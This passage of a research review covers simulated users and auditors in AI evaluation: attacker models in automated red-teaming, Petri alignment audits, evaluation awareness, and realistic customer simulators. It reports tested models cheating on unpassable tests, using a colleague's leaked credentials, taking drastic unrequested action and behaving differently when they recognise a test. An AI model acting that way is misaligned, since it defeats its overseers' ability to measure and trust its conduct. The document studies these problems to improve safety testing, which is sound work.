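| STREAMS-SFT | 9.39 (2nd) | 7.37 (8th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.52 (5th) | 9.33 (1st) |
| Gemini 3.1 | 7.62 (6th) | 8.60 (4th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.13 (8th) | 8.33 (5th) |
| SoulChat2.0 | 7.06 (10th) | 5.39 (11th) |

All four general-purpose models scored higher with resistant clients than with cooperative ones, while 14 of the 15 specialised systems scored lower. Cooperative clients therefore inflated only some of the scores, but they also changed which system ranked first. On another of the judge's scales for counsellors, however, all 19 systems scored lower with resistant clients.

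Qin and colleagues argue that the general-purpose models did well by avoiding resistance. These models often explained psychological ideas or asked safe questions, and the judge may have rewarded the resulting smooth conversations. This explanation fits Gemini 3.1, whose clients resisted in only 8% of turns, and perhaps GPT-5.4 (26%), but it fits DeepSeek-V3.2 (43%) and MiniMax-M2.5 (52%) less well.

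Four licensed therapists also rated conversations from six of the systems. They gave STREAMS-RG the highest scores for strategy, for staying on the main issue and for making progress. Qin and colleagues say this contradicts the judge's ranking. But none of the six was a general-purpose model used alone, so the ratings do not show whether GPT-5.4 should have ranked first.

The researchers also propose an automatic score that gives less weight to predictable clients:

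I = Σ_t w_t × pmi(p_t; c_{t+1}) / Σ_t w_t, where w_t = −log₂ p(p_t)

Here p_t is the client's message and c_{t+1} is the counsellor's reply. The pmi (pointwise mutual information) term is higher when the reply is more likely after that message than in general. The weight w_t is larger for unexpected messages, so a client's routine agreement gets little weight.

GPT-5.4 scored highest with resistant clients, at 1.15, up from 0.47 with cooperative ones. Gemini 3.1's score fell from 0.93 to 0.37. Qin and colleagues still regard GPT-5.4's replies as avoidance. A reply can respond specifically to what a client has just said and still steer the conversation away from the reason for their reluctance, which the formula cannot measure.

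## Records of automated red-teaming and alignment audits

Red-teaming is a safety test in which someone tries to make a system misbehave. In automated red-teaming, a language model called the attacker model writes messages to provoke unsafe behaviour. An alignment audit is broader. Its auditor, also a language model, invents scenarios and plays the users and tools in them to find out whether the tested system deceives people, takes drastic action on its own or goes along with misuse.

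An attacker that refuses its role, or gradually stops attacking, makes the tested system look safer than it is. Both have happened, although the figures come from small or preliminary experiments. Researchers who study auditors more often report that the scenarios look staged and that some auditors press too hard.

### Attacks that never reach the tested model

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) first tried GPT-4 as an attacker. In these preliminary runs, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. The model dates from 2023 and the paper does not report the number of requests, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

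The following example is invented. An attacker makes ten attempts on a model, and each has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.20)¹⁰ = 89%

Now suppose that the attacker refuses to write 85% of its attempts. Each planned attempt then succeeds with a probability of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰ = 26%

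The tested model is equally vulnerable in both cases, but the second result makes it look much safer.

Testers can correct part of this error by counting only the attempts that the attacker sends. It sends 15 of 100 planned attempts, and three succeed, which gives the true rate of 20%. The correction fails if the attacker refuses the most dangerous requests most often, because the attempts it sends are then mostly milder ones.

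To avoid refusals, Owiredu-Ashley trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model specifically as an attacker. In a pilot study, the attacker pursued five harmful goals, each once against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with up to ten turns per conversation. It succeeded in four of the 15 conversations. The pilot cannot rank the three models because it had only one conversation per goal and model.

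Even this attacker refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini. The paper describes this as losing 3 of Gemini's 10 possible turns, but that doesn't match its reported averages. Gemini's five conversations averaged 8.2 turns, or 41 in total, so the attacker lost about 7% of them to refusals. Across all three models, it lost 3 of 115 turns, or less than 3%.

Owiredu-Ashley warns that Gemini faced fewer attacks than the other models, but by the corrected count Gemini received 38, GPT-5.2 received 42 and Claude received 32. Claude received the fewest because two of its conversations ended when the attacker succeeded on the first turn. The refusals therefore explain little of the difference between the models.

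The pilot also shows a weakness in the invented example, which gives every attempt the same chance of success. Three of the 15 first attempts (20%) succeeded, but only one of roughly 100 later turns did. If later attempts had succeeded as often as the first ones, about 13 of the 15 conversations would have ended in success.

If only the first message that arrives is likely to succeed, the attacker's refusals may lower the measured success rate less. With ten turns and an 85% refusal rate, the attacker would send at least one message in 80% of conversations, and a true success rate of 20% would be measured as 16%. ADVERSA, however, ends a conversation after two refusals in a row. Under that rule, 72% of conversations would end before the tested model received anything, and the measured success rate would fall to 6%.

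Attack success also depends on the attacker's capability, so willingness alone is not enough.

### An attacker that thanked its opponent

Before the pilot, Owiredu-Ashley ran longer conversations of up to 30 turns with the specially trained attacker. After about 15 turns, the attacker gradually abandoned its goal and began to copy the tested model's helpful tone. Between turns 20 and 30, it wrote lines that contained no attack, such as "Thank you for your thoughtful insights".

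This is role drift. The record contains 30 attacker messages and no refusals, but only about half of them are attacks. A tester who counted messages would overestimate how much pressure the tested model had withstood.

Owiredu-Ashley attributes the drift to the attacker's training on single messages. In a long conversation, the other side's polite replies make up more and more of the text that the attacker continues, and its style moves towards theirs. The attacker was also built from an assistant-trained Llama model, which may contribute. The paper does not compare this attacker with one built from a base model or report how often the drift occurred.

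For the pilot, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and told the attacker not to compliment or mirror the tested model. Because the pilot combined both changes, it is unclear whether the instruction helped or ten turns were too few for drift to appear.

In the pilot's conversations without a successful attack, the tested models' replies settled close to outright refusal by turns 6 to 10. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models recognised the hostile intent and became more guarded. Drift could produce the same pattern if the attacker became less persistent, and the paper has no separate measure of how hard the attacker was still trying.

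### Training the attacker with its opponent

Another way to get a more committed attacker is to train it against a model that is learning to resist. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender at the same time. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks, so they used a version that does not refuse. The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B could play the attacker.

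The attacker starts from a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. It earns a reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Paulus and colleagues decided against rewarding the attacker for every bad reply, because it could then win by making the defender produce nonsense.

They also kept the attacker and defender as separate models. They argue that if one model played both roles, its training as a defender could make it refuse to attack.

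The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B on three existing sets of test prompts. The fixed attacker had learned to write in the required format but had not been trained to succeed.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Trained with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Trained with a learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

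Most of the improvement occurred even when the attacker was fixed. Letting the attacker learn as well roughly halved the success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench.

The training also made the defenders more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Qwen complied with 94.4% of such requests in WildJailbreak, down from 100%. Llama complied with 69.9%, down from 98.8%, so part of its apparent safety came from refusing too much.

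Testers can also use the trained attacker on other models. With ten attempts per request, the Qwen attacker succeeded at least once on 55.6% of HarmBench requests to the original Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 45.0% to 61.6% for three established automated methods. Against the defender it had trained with, the attacker succeeded on 11.3% of requests, while one of the established methods succeeded on 25.3%. A developer who tests a defender only against its training partner could therefore miss more than half of the weaknesses that another attacker would find.

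### How Petri's auditor works

An attacker model only has to write messages, while an auditor has to invent the whole situation. Petri is an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. An audit has five steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario or a behaviour to investigate.
2. The auditor makes a plan, then writes the tested model's standing instructions and invents tools for it to use.
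3. The auditor writes the user's messages. When the tested model uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
4. If an approach does not work, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.
5. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy, and picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read.

The first release of Petri had 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic used to test 14 models. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has now handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

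Letting the auditor return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again partly makes up for its weaknesses, because the tested model never sees the failed attempt. But the auditor also plays every other part in the scenario, so its habits can affect the result. It might write a user who is too agreeable, a manager who approves everything or a tool that works too smoothly. Anthropic acknowledges that using current AI systems as auditors puts "fundamental limits" on what the tests can achieve.

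### An auditor that picked up the tested model's habit

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an earlier auditor that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Researchers tested it on models they had given unusual behaviours, and it found seven out of ten of those behaviours.

One test model was made to "grow more pepper [probably 'peppier'] as the conversation gets longer". In the transcript Anthropic shows, the auditor picked up the same behaviour. ADVERSA's attacker likewise took on the tone of the model it was talking to.

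An attacker that becomes friendly stops testing the other model's safety, whereas an auditor that becomes excited along with the tested model may encourage it, making the habit look stronger than it would be with a calm person. Anthropic gives only this one example and no rate, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

Two copies of a model can also lead each other into unusual behaviour. When Claude Opus 4 talked for long enough with another copy of itself, rather than with a person who might have changed the subject, it very often began to express what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss".

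### Staged scenarios and too much pressure

An auditor that is not over-cooperative can still be unrealistic. For example, it might simulate a manager who threatens the tested model in every message, which few real managers do. The tested model may then recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in real use.

Audits have increasingly linked the choices of Anthropic's recent models to their awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits. The analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The paper notes that these figures do not measure whether awareness made the models behave better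 or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates two kinds of clues that can make the tested model suspicious. Some are part of the scenario, such as giving the model unusual authority, and removing them would change what the audit measures. Others are avoidable, such as implausible users, inconsistent tool results and obvious bait. To reduce the avoidable clues, Anthropic rewrote many seed instructions and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and can trigger a rewrite before the tested model sees it.

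Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2% and the new instructions alone by 21.7%. But the audits became more realistic partly by becoming a weaker test. Several tested models also took less unrequested action, and after reading the transcripts, Anthropic found that this was likely because the bait now came later and was less prominent, so some models missed it.

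A model can suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it, so researchers also measure a realism win rate. A judge model compares an audit with a real conversation and picks the one that seems more realistic. The win rate is how often it picks the audit, which would be about 50% if the judge could not tell the two apart.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used this measure on 50 audits of a coding assistant. Each audit included a test that no honest fix could pass, and the simulated user asked the assistant not to change the tests. The realism win rate was 4.6% with Petri's usual method and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool descriptions and code.

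In its reasoning, the judge cited clues including code that was "too clean", unrealistic user behaviour and artificial pressure. It mentioned all three less often when the auditor had real materials. Inconsistent tool results became slightly more common, probably because the auditor had more details to keep track of. The rate at which the assistant cheated did not change significantly.

An audit for cheating can yield no usable result if the auditor plays the user as too cooperative or too demanding. Kissane and colleagues wanted to count only cheating that the assistant had started on its own, so they excluded cases in which the user gave permission to change the tests or demanded that the tests pass at any cost.

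Simulated users were harder to make realistic than code. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor many real user messages as inspiration for conversations that tested sycophancy, but this barely made the conversations more realistic. A companion post describes an attempt to use a prompt generator built from a base model.

Even among real conversations, the judge found harmful ones less realistic than ordinary ones. This biases the measure, so some scenarios may score badly however well the auditor performs. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the win rate was close to zero even with real materials. Rewriting the seed instruction raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it only to 19.3%.

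### A gentler auditor can find more

More realistic auditors tend to apply less pressure. Whether this makes them easier opponents depends on the tested model, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

In the researchers' method, the auditor writes four drafts of each action. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, the auditor revises them, and the copy chooses the one that looks most like real use. The researchers ran up to 149 scenarios with each tested model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor.

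| Tested model | Realism win rate, usual method | Realism win rate, with redrafting | Concerning behaviour with redrafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Increased |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Increased |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Increased |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Decreased |

A copy of each tested model judged the realism of its audits, so the win rates are not comparable between rows. GPT-5.5's low figures could mean that it is better at spotting audits, not that its audits were less realistic.

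For every tested model, redrafting made the audits longer, more gradual and less blunt. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had mostly been drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the gentler audits no longer provoked it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, went along with harmful requests more often when they were less obvious. Both Claude models also gave in more often to a sympathetic user who disagreed with them once. For at least some models, a pleasant simulated user can therefore be a harder test than a hostile one.

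Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using the extra computing power for more attempts, giving the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several versions of each conversation. The worst version showed more concerning behaviour than the redrafted audits but was less realistic. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic version had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for redrafting on the same scenarios.

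Redrafting also led some auditors away from their assignment, especially when GPT-5.5 was the critic. Its criticism reflected the audit's purpose in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. In a small test with ten audits per condition, replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 brought the auditor back to its task. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to comment on high-stakes actions, which made the audits less realistic but kept them closer to their purpose.

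Anthropic says that Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which runs the tested model with the instructions and software it would have in real use. In coding audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, this method raised the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%. Combining it with redrafting worked better than either method alone.

### Auditors that observe

Gram, a 2026 auditing framework, addresses excessive pressure more directly by telling the auditor to observe the tested model instead of red-teaming it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, adapted this instruction for audits that begin with a real conversation. They took 100 sessions between programmers and a coding agent, cut each off partway through, and had the auditor simulate the user and the tools for at most three more exchanges.

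In a sample of 90 audits, the realism win rate was 42%, almost the same as the 43% for the real sessions they continued. When the auditor had the same instruction to observe but invented the scenario, the rate was 29%. Most of the realism therefore seems to come from starting with a real session. Lim and Neo did not test Petri's usual instruction, so the effect of telling the auditor to observe is unclear. There was also little time for role drift in three exchanges.

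An auditor that observes does not always give the tested model a chance to misbehave. In one scenario, the model's own login fails and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file. The tested models used the colleague's details in 1 to 6 of 100 audits. In some of the other audits, the model never ran a command that would have revealed those details.

When the details don't appear in an audit, the effect is the same as when an attacker refuses to send its messages. If the details had appeared in only half of the audits, a misuse rate of 6 in 100 audits would mean misuse in 12 of every 100 real opportunities. Lim and Neo accept fewer opportunities in return for greater realism, and suggest that future work also measure the quality of the audit itself.

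### Which models serve as auditors

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors. *Petri*, an online summary that covers the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Using models from two companies makes the results depend less on one model's habits, although both companies train their models to be assistants.

Anthropic also runs a larger internal audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another page of the same summary, describes 2,300 sessions per tested model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

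Lim and Neo chose DeepSeek V4 Flash because it was cheap, capable and able to read long conversations. Capability seems to matter, since Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But a model's price and general capability don't show whether it will play an unpleasant user convincingly, or keep doing so in a long conversation.

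Developers can avoid many refusals by using a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines as a version without safeguards. Such a model might still be too polite or drift out of its role because it was trained to be helpful.

Anthropic uses helpful-only versions when the tested model itself has to play the attacker. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign, the fully trained model refused. These refusals would have hidden what the model could do, so Anthropic measured the abilities of the helpful-only version.

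In a test of its ability to influence simulated people, the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people were simulated. If simulated people are too cooperative, and therefore easier to persuade than real ones, the test makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A simulated attacker that refuses to attack has the opposite effect, making the tested model look safer than it is.

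## Instructing simulators to be difficult

A developer whose simulator is too cooperative can tell it to be more difficult, without a new model or any training. Instructions change how a simulator writes, and elaborate ones can make the tested system fail much more often. It is harder to make the simulator behave as people do and also have the tested system succeed as often as it would with people.

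### Four kinds of difficult customer

Real customers ask for things a company doesn't offer, wander off the subject, lose their temper and send half-finished messages. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built a simulator that can do each of these. GPT-4.1 mini plays an ordinary customer, and extra steps add the difficult behaviour:

- For requests for unavailable services, a model reads the customer's goal and adds three requests that the agent's tools cannot carry out. One example is a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no seat option.
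- For digressions, a model invents a remark or question that suits a randomly chosen personality and merges it with the customer's message. If the agent ignores it, the customer complains.
- Impatience can start when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information but has not finished. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the customer stays cynical.
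- For incomplete messages, a model shortens what the customer wrote to something like "Book train, 2", or a program cuts the message off partway through.

If a simulated difficult customer never gives the travel date, the task is impossible and the agent's failure doesn't measure its ability. The researchers therefore split each goal into pieces of information and had a model keep a list of those the customer had not yet given. If a message was cut off and a date was lost, the date went back on the list. The customer could not end the conversation until the list was empty, and a second check stopped it from leaving while the agent still needed a confirmation. GPT-4o mini then read every finished conversation, and the researchers reran any in which something essential was missing.

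They tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains. The table gives success rates averaged across the five agents and for the best agent, GPT-4.1 mini.

| Customer's behaviour | MultiWOZ, average | MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1 mini | τ-bench, average | τ-bench, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 61.0% | 92.7% | 29.7% | 45.5% |
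| Unavailable services | 54.1% | 89.3% | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Digressions | 46.6% | 89.3% | 22.7% | 39.5% |
| Impatience | 55.1% | 90.7% | 26.8% | 45.1% |
| Incomplete messages | 49.5% | 88.2% | 27.8% | 45.4% |

Digressions reduced performance the most, and distracted agents more often failed to book anything. Impatience had a smaller effect. All five agents apologised far more to angry customers, which used up some of the 30 steps they had for each task. Shim and colleagues consider 30 steps sufficient, but they also attribute some failures to agents running out of steps, so part of the fall in performance depends on that limit.

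Describing the difficult behaviour in the prompt, without the extra steps, had a weaker effect when the researchers tested customers who combined two difficult behaviours. On the MultiWOZ tasks, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell from 93.5% to an average of 88.3% with the prompt alone, and from 92.7% to 80.9% with the full system. An assistant can therefore play a much more difficult customer than a simple prompt produces.

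Nine people compared conversations from the two versions and judged the full system more realistic about 70% of the time. But both versions were simulators, and no real customers attempted the tasks. The researchers also chose how often the difficult behaviour occurred. The experiment shows which behaviours these agents handle badly, but not whether their success rate with real customers would be closer to 80.9% or 88.3%.

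### Harder is not the same as more faithful

A simulator can lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to how people behave, such as failing to follow its role description. A score lower than the agent would get with people is as wrong as a higher one. To be more faithful, a simulator has to be difficult about as often as people are, and in the same situations.

Chen, whose simulated parents had shown too much interest in a matchmaking service, tried to correct them with a new prompt. It allowed the simulator to be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory, to avoid a topic, or not to respond. Chen placed each message on a scale from 0 (resisting the sale) to 4 (deciding to buy) and calculated the simulator's bias:

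D = simulated stage − real stage

With the original prompt, D averaged 0.09 for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 for those who did not. The new prompt cut the overall bias to about a fifth, but the gap between the two groups barely narrowed, from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations, because the simulator was now too reluctant when it played parents who eventually paid.

Suppose the new prompt lowered every simulated message by 0.25. D would then be −0.16 for buyers and 0.15 for non-buyers. With equal numbers of each, the average D would be almost zero, although the simulator would be wrong about both groups.

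Chen suggests that the cause is assistant training, which rewards engagement, rather than a badly written prompt. But some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because the simulator had only the parent's profile and the conversation so far, while the real parent also knew, for example, how much they wanted the service. Even a simulator that reproduced the exact mix of replies parents give at that point could not predict which parents would pay, so it would seem too keen compared with those who didn't and too reluctant compared with those who did.

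In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues distinguish the realism of a group of simulated users from the realism of each individual. Chen's new prompt improved the group's average but did little to make each individual more realistic. That improvement may be enough for estimating an average success rate, but not for testing whether a sales agent can recognise a customer who is about to leave.

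### Describing real customers in the prompt

Researchers who have measured how people behave can put their findings into the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, with GPT-5 mini as the customer in 25 airline and 25 retail tasks. In the new prompt, they told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

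| | People | Ordinary prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a politeness word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

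The customer became less polite and gave less information at the start, as intended. It also became twice as uncertain as people, and showed less emotion although the prompt asked for more. Its USI, a 0–100 score of how closely it resembles people, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The calibration error, which measures how far the agent's success rates with simulated customers are from its success rates with people, rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

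The USI fell mostly because the calibration error grew and the score for reactions to errors dropped. That score depends on rare words, so a few messages can change it considerably. The calibration error is more worrying for an evaluation, though it doesn't show whether the agent now succeeded too often or too rarely. Zhou and colleagues tried only one prompt with one model, and they do not conclude that prompting cannot work.

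### Exaggerated directions and profiles of real users

Many of τ-bench's role descriptions already include directions about mood. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) found that models interpret these directions very differently. Given the direction "You are extremely distraught", GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset, while Llama 3 70B added stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears. Zhu and colleagues call this exaggeration "directive amplification".

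When a language model removed the directions about mood and manner from the τ-bench tasks, GPT-5 mini's rate of frustration words fell from 16.7% to 2.1%, and its average message shrank from 1,218 characters to 514. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, from 1.2% to 0.9%. Two benchmarks with the same written instructions can therefore present an agent with very different customers if they use different models to simulate them.

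Removing the directions raised the agent's average success rate on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4% across six simulators, but made almost no difference on airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the directions had made the retail tasks artificially hard. The largest gain, from 60.5% to 77.2%, came with GPT-4o, whose language had barely changed, so exaggerated language cannot fully explain the improvement. Removing the directions may also have simplified what some customers wanted.

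Zhu and colleagues then replaced the invented directions with profiles of real people. GPT-4o read the conversations of 7,275 WildChat users and wrote up to 15 commands for each user, with examples from that user's messages. One command is to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", and it comes with examples of the user doing so. The examples show the simulator how far to go, since it can exaggerate a trait when given only the command.

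For each of 600 real conversations, the researchers simulated the same user with and without a profile, after removing from the profile any examples that came from that conversation. A judge model then decided whether the real and simulated users matched in five respects. The average match rate was 24.2% without the profile and 45.3% with it. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way, so the effect is clearer in the other four respects (personality, writing style, sharing of information and pacing), where the average rose from 6.9% to 33.3%.

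The profiles lowered the agent's average success from 48.3% to 45.1% on airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% on retail tasks. Most of the retail drop came from one simulator, gpt-oss-20b, where success fell by 15.5 points. With the other five, success changed by an average of about one point. Zhu and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b ignored its persona instructions, so its result is poor evidence that realistic customers are harder to serve.

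Some of the reported failures occurred because the simulator no longer played its part properly. One terse customer did not specify which two reservations to cancel, and the agent cancelled four. Another was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. Given a hesitant person's profile, it was too cooperative and agreed to cancel the first time the agent offered, which lowered the agent's score.

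Kantharuban and Mueller later tested the same kind of profile on recorded τ-bench conversations, using a version of Zhu and colleagues' matching test. The match rate rose from 0.28 to 0.42 with GPT-5.4 Mini, but fell from 0.23 to 0.14 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and from 0.19 to 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B. They left out the example messages to avoid copying from the test conversations, which may have disadvantaged the method.

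### Searching for realistic personas

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, use an automated search to find instructions that make a simulator resemble people. Their method, PPol, improves a small program that writes personas:

1. The program writes up to ten personas for a task. Each is a set of extra instructions about how the customer communicates, while the customer's goal stays the same.
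2. The simulator attempts the task with each persona, and the researchers measure 19 features of its messages, such as length, politeness and how early it gives an order number.
3. The program receives a score for how closely the resulting conversations resemble human ones.
4. A language model reads the score and some of the best and worst conversations, then edits the program. The cycle repeats up to 70 times.

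The score has two parts:

M = λ_h × P + λ_b × B

P is the average probability that a conversation is human, according to a classifier trained to tell people from the ordinary simulator. B measures coverage, and is high when every human conversation has a simulated one close to it and vice versa. A program that produced the same angry customer ten times would score low on B. The weights λ_h and λ_b add up to 1, and coverage counts for more as the number of personas grows.

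The search produced much more concrete instructions than "be terse". Some personas, including a distracted commuter and a forgetful older person, leave order numbers out of their opening message or answer only one of the agent's questions at a time.

The table shows behavioural alignment on airline tasks, which is the average of the four behaviour scores in the USI.

| Simulator | Ordinary prompt | Personas requested directly | PPol before the search | PPol after the search | People |
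|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.2 | 48.1 | 55.2 | 70.8 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.3 | 52.4 | 59.2 | 72.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 41.1 | 40.9 | 46.2 | 72.4 | 88.0 |

Asking a model for ten personas at once did not help any of the three simulators, so the improvement came from the search and its comparison with human conversations. The search found similarly human-like personas even when it started from customers who were polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient, so the difficult behaviour did not come only from the starting personas.

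The alignment score uses the same features as the search, so some improvement was likely. In a more independent test, sixteen people read 87 retail conversations without knowing who had written the customer's messages. They judged PPol's customers to be human 80.4% of the time, real customers 80.0% and the ordinary simulator 46.5%.

A simulated customer can sound human without accurately predicting how well an agent will do with real customers. Kantharuban and Mueller compared several simulation methods, including PPol, and found that ranking them by resemblance to people gave a different order from ranking them by how well they reproduced agents' results with people. Neither part of PPol's score rewards matching those results.

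Kantharuban and Mueller propose another way to write personas, called CUE. A language model compares a real user's messages with what four ordinary simulators wrote at the same points, and turns the differences into commands. Smaller models then learn to produce such commands from a recorded conversation, and the model playing the customer needs no training. Kantharuban and Mueller report that CUE reproduces agents' success rates and types of failure better than the other persona methods they tested, although its training does not use success or failure as a target.

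### Information that the agent has to earn

A fixed persona can make a simulated customer guarded, but a guarded person may open up to someone who listens well. Some simulated therapy clients already resist or cooperate depending on the counsellor's approach. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tests of AI companions, which people talk to for emotional support. Its simulated user reveals private information only if the companion's behaviour earns it. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the full rules for this disclosure gate.

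Each simulated user has a list of things to reveal, which the companion cannot see. Surface items are facts, middle items are feelings and core items are deep vulnerabilities. Most private items also have a guard, which is a way of avoiding the subject, such as joking or playing it down.

A trust level from 0 to 4 determines how much the user may reveal. The conversation starts at 0, and each of the companion's replies can change the level:

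| What the companion's reply does | Effect on the trust level |
|---|---|
| Shows accurate understanding of what the user said | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Keeps this up until the user feels safe | Rises from 2 to 3 |
| Responds well to a painful disclosure | Rises from 3 to 4 |
| Sustains the existing trust | No change |
| Rushes into advice | No change |
| Is bland | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
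| Touches a sore point | Falls by 1 |
| Judges or lectures the user | Falls by 1 |

At levels 0 and 1, the user may reveal only surface items. Middle items become available at level 2 and core items at level 4, though the user may still keep an available item private. The user also becomes more guarded after a reply that is judgemental or touches a sore point.

In one example, a woman says her parents keep pressing her to meet possible husbands. If the companion argues that they mean well, it touches a sore point, and she jokes to hide her wish for company. If it recognises how wearing the pressure is, the level rises to 2 and she may admit she does want someone. With more trust, she may mention that her last partner left her. Her fear that nobody will ever truly want her is a core item, and she may never reveal it.

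The rules are design choices, not a description of how people behave. From level 4, a bland reply lowers trust to 1, while a lecture lowers it only to 3. Liu and colleagues wanted bland replies to reduce trust without causing a retreat, but they acknowledge that nothing in the psychology they drew on directly supports this rule.

Models were fine-tuned to follow the gate, mostly on invented conversations in which a program had applied the rules. In the test of each simulator, 100 personas each talked to a supportive companion and to one that touched sore points. A persona scored 1 in a conversation if it went beyond surface items and 0 if it did not, and the simulator's score was the average difference between the two conversations. A large model without this training scored 0.09 in Chinese and 0.14 in English, while trained simulators reached 0.53 and 0.68.

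This test separates responsiveness from difficulty, since a simulator that never reveals anything scores 0, and so does one that reveals everything.

Prompting achieved part of the same effect. GPT-5.3 followed the gate when its prompt explained the rules for each item, but lost about two fifths of the effect without those explanations. When a prompted GPT-5.1 played the user for 12 companions, they scored about 0.52 points higher than with the benchmark's own simulator. No companion moved more than two places in the ranking, so the ranking alone would not have shown that the new user was easier.

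The evidence that real people follow the gate is weaker. In real conversations with AI companions, people revealed deep material more often after the companion had earned it under the rules, but the gate did not reliably predict how much a person eventually revealed. Five members of the research team also compared a real user's next message with one from a trained simulator. They mistook the simulator's message for the real one 37.8% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

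## Base models and fine-tuning on human messages

A prompt can tell an assistant how people behave, but the model still has its assistant training. Developers can instead fine-tune a model on messages that people wrote, and can start from a base model. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous and colleagues did both to build the simulator UserLM. It writes much more like a person than prompted assistants do, and it gives in less often. But it also leaves out information and strays from its instructions, which can make the system being tested look worse than it is.

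### Learning to write the user's turn

Naous and colleagues began with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat. Many were near-copies that came from templates, one of which appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. Removing the copies left 384,336 conversations, which the researchers prepared in three steps:

1. GPT-4o read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted, leaving out the details. One summary describes a user who wants recommendations of places to see in Algeria.
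2. The researchers trained UserLM to predict the user's next message, instead of the assistant's reply, from the summary and the conversation so far.
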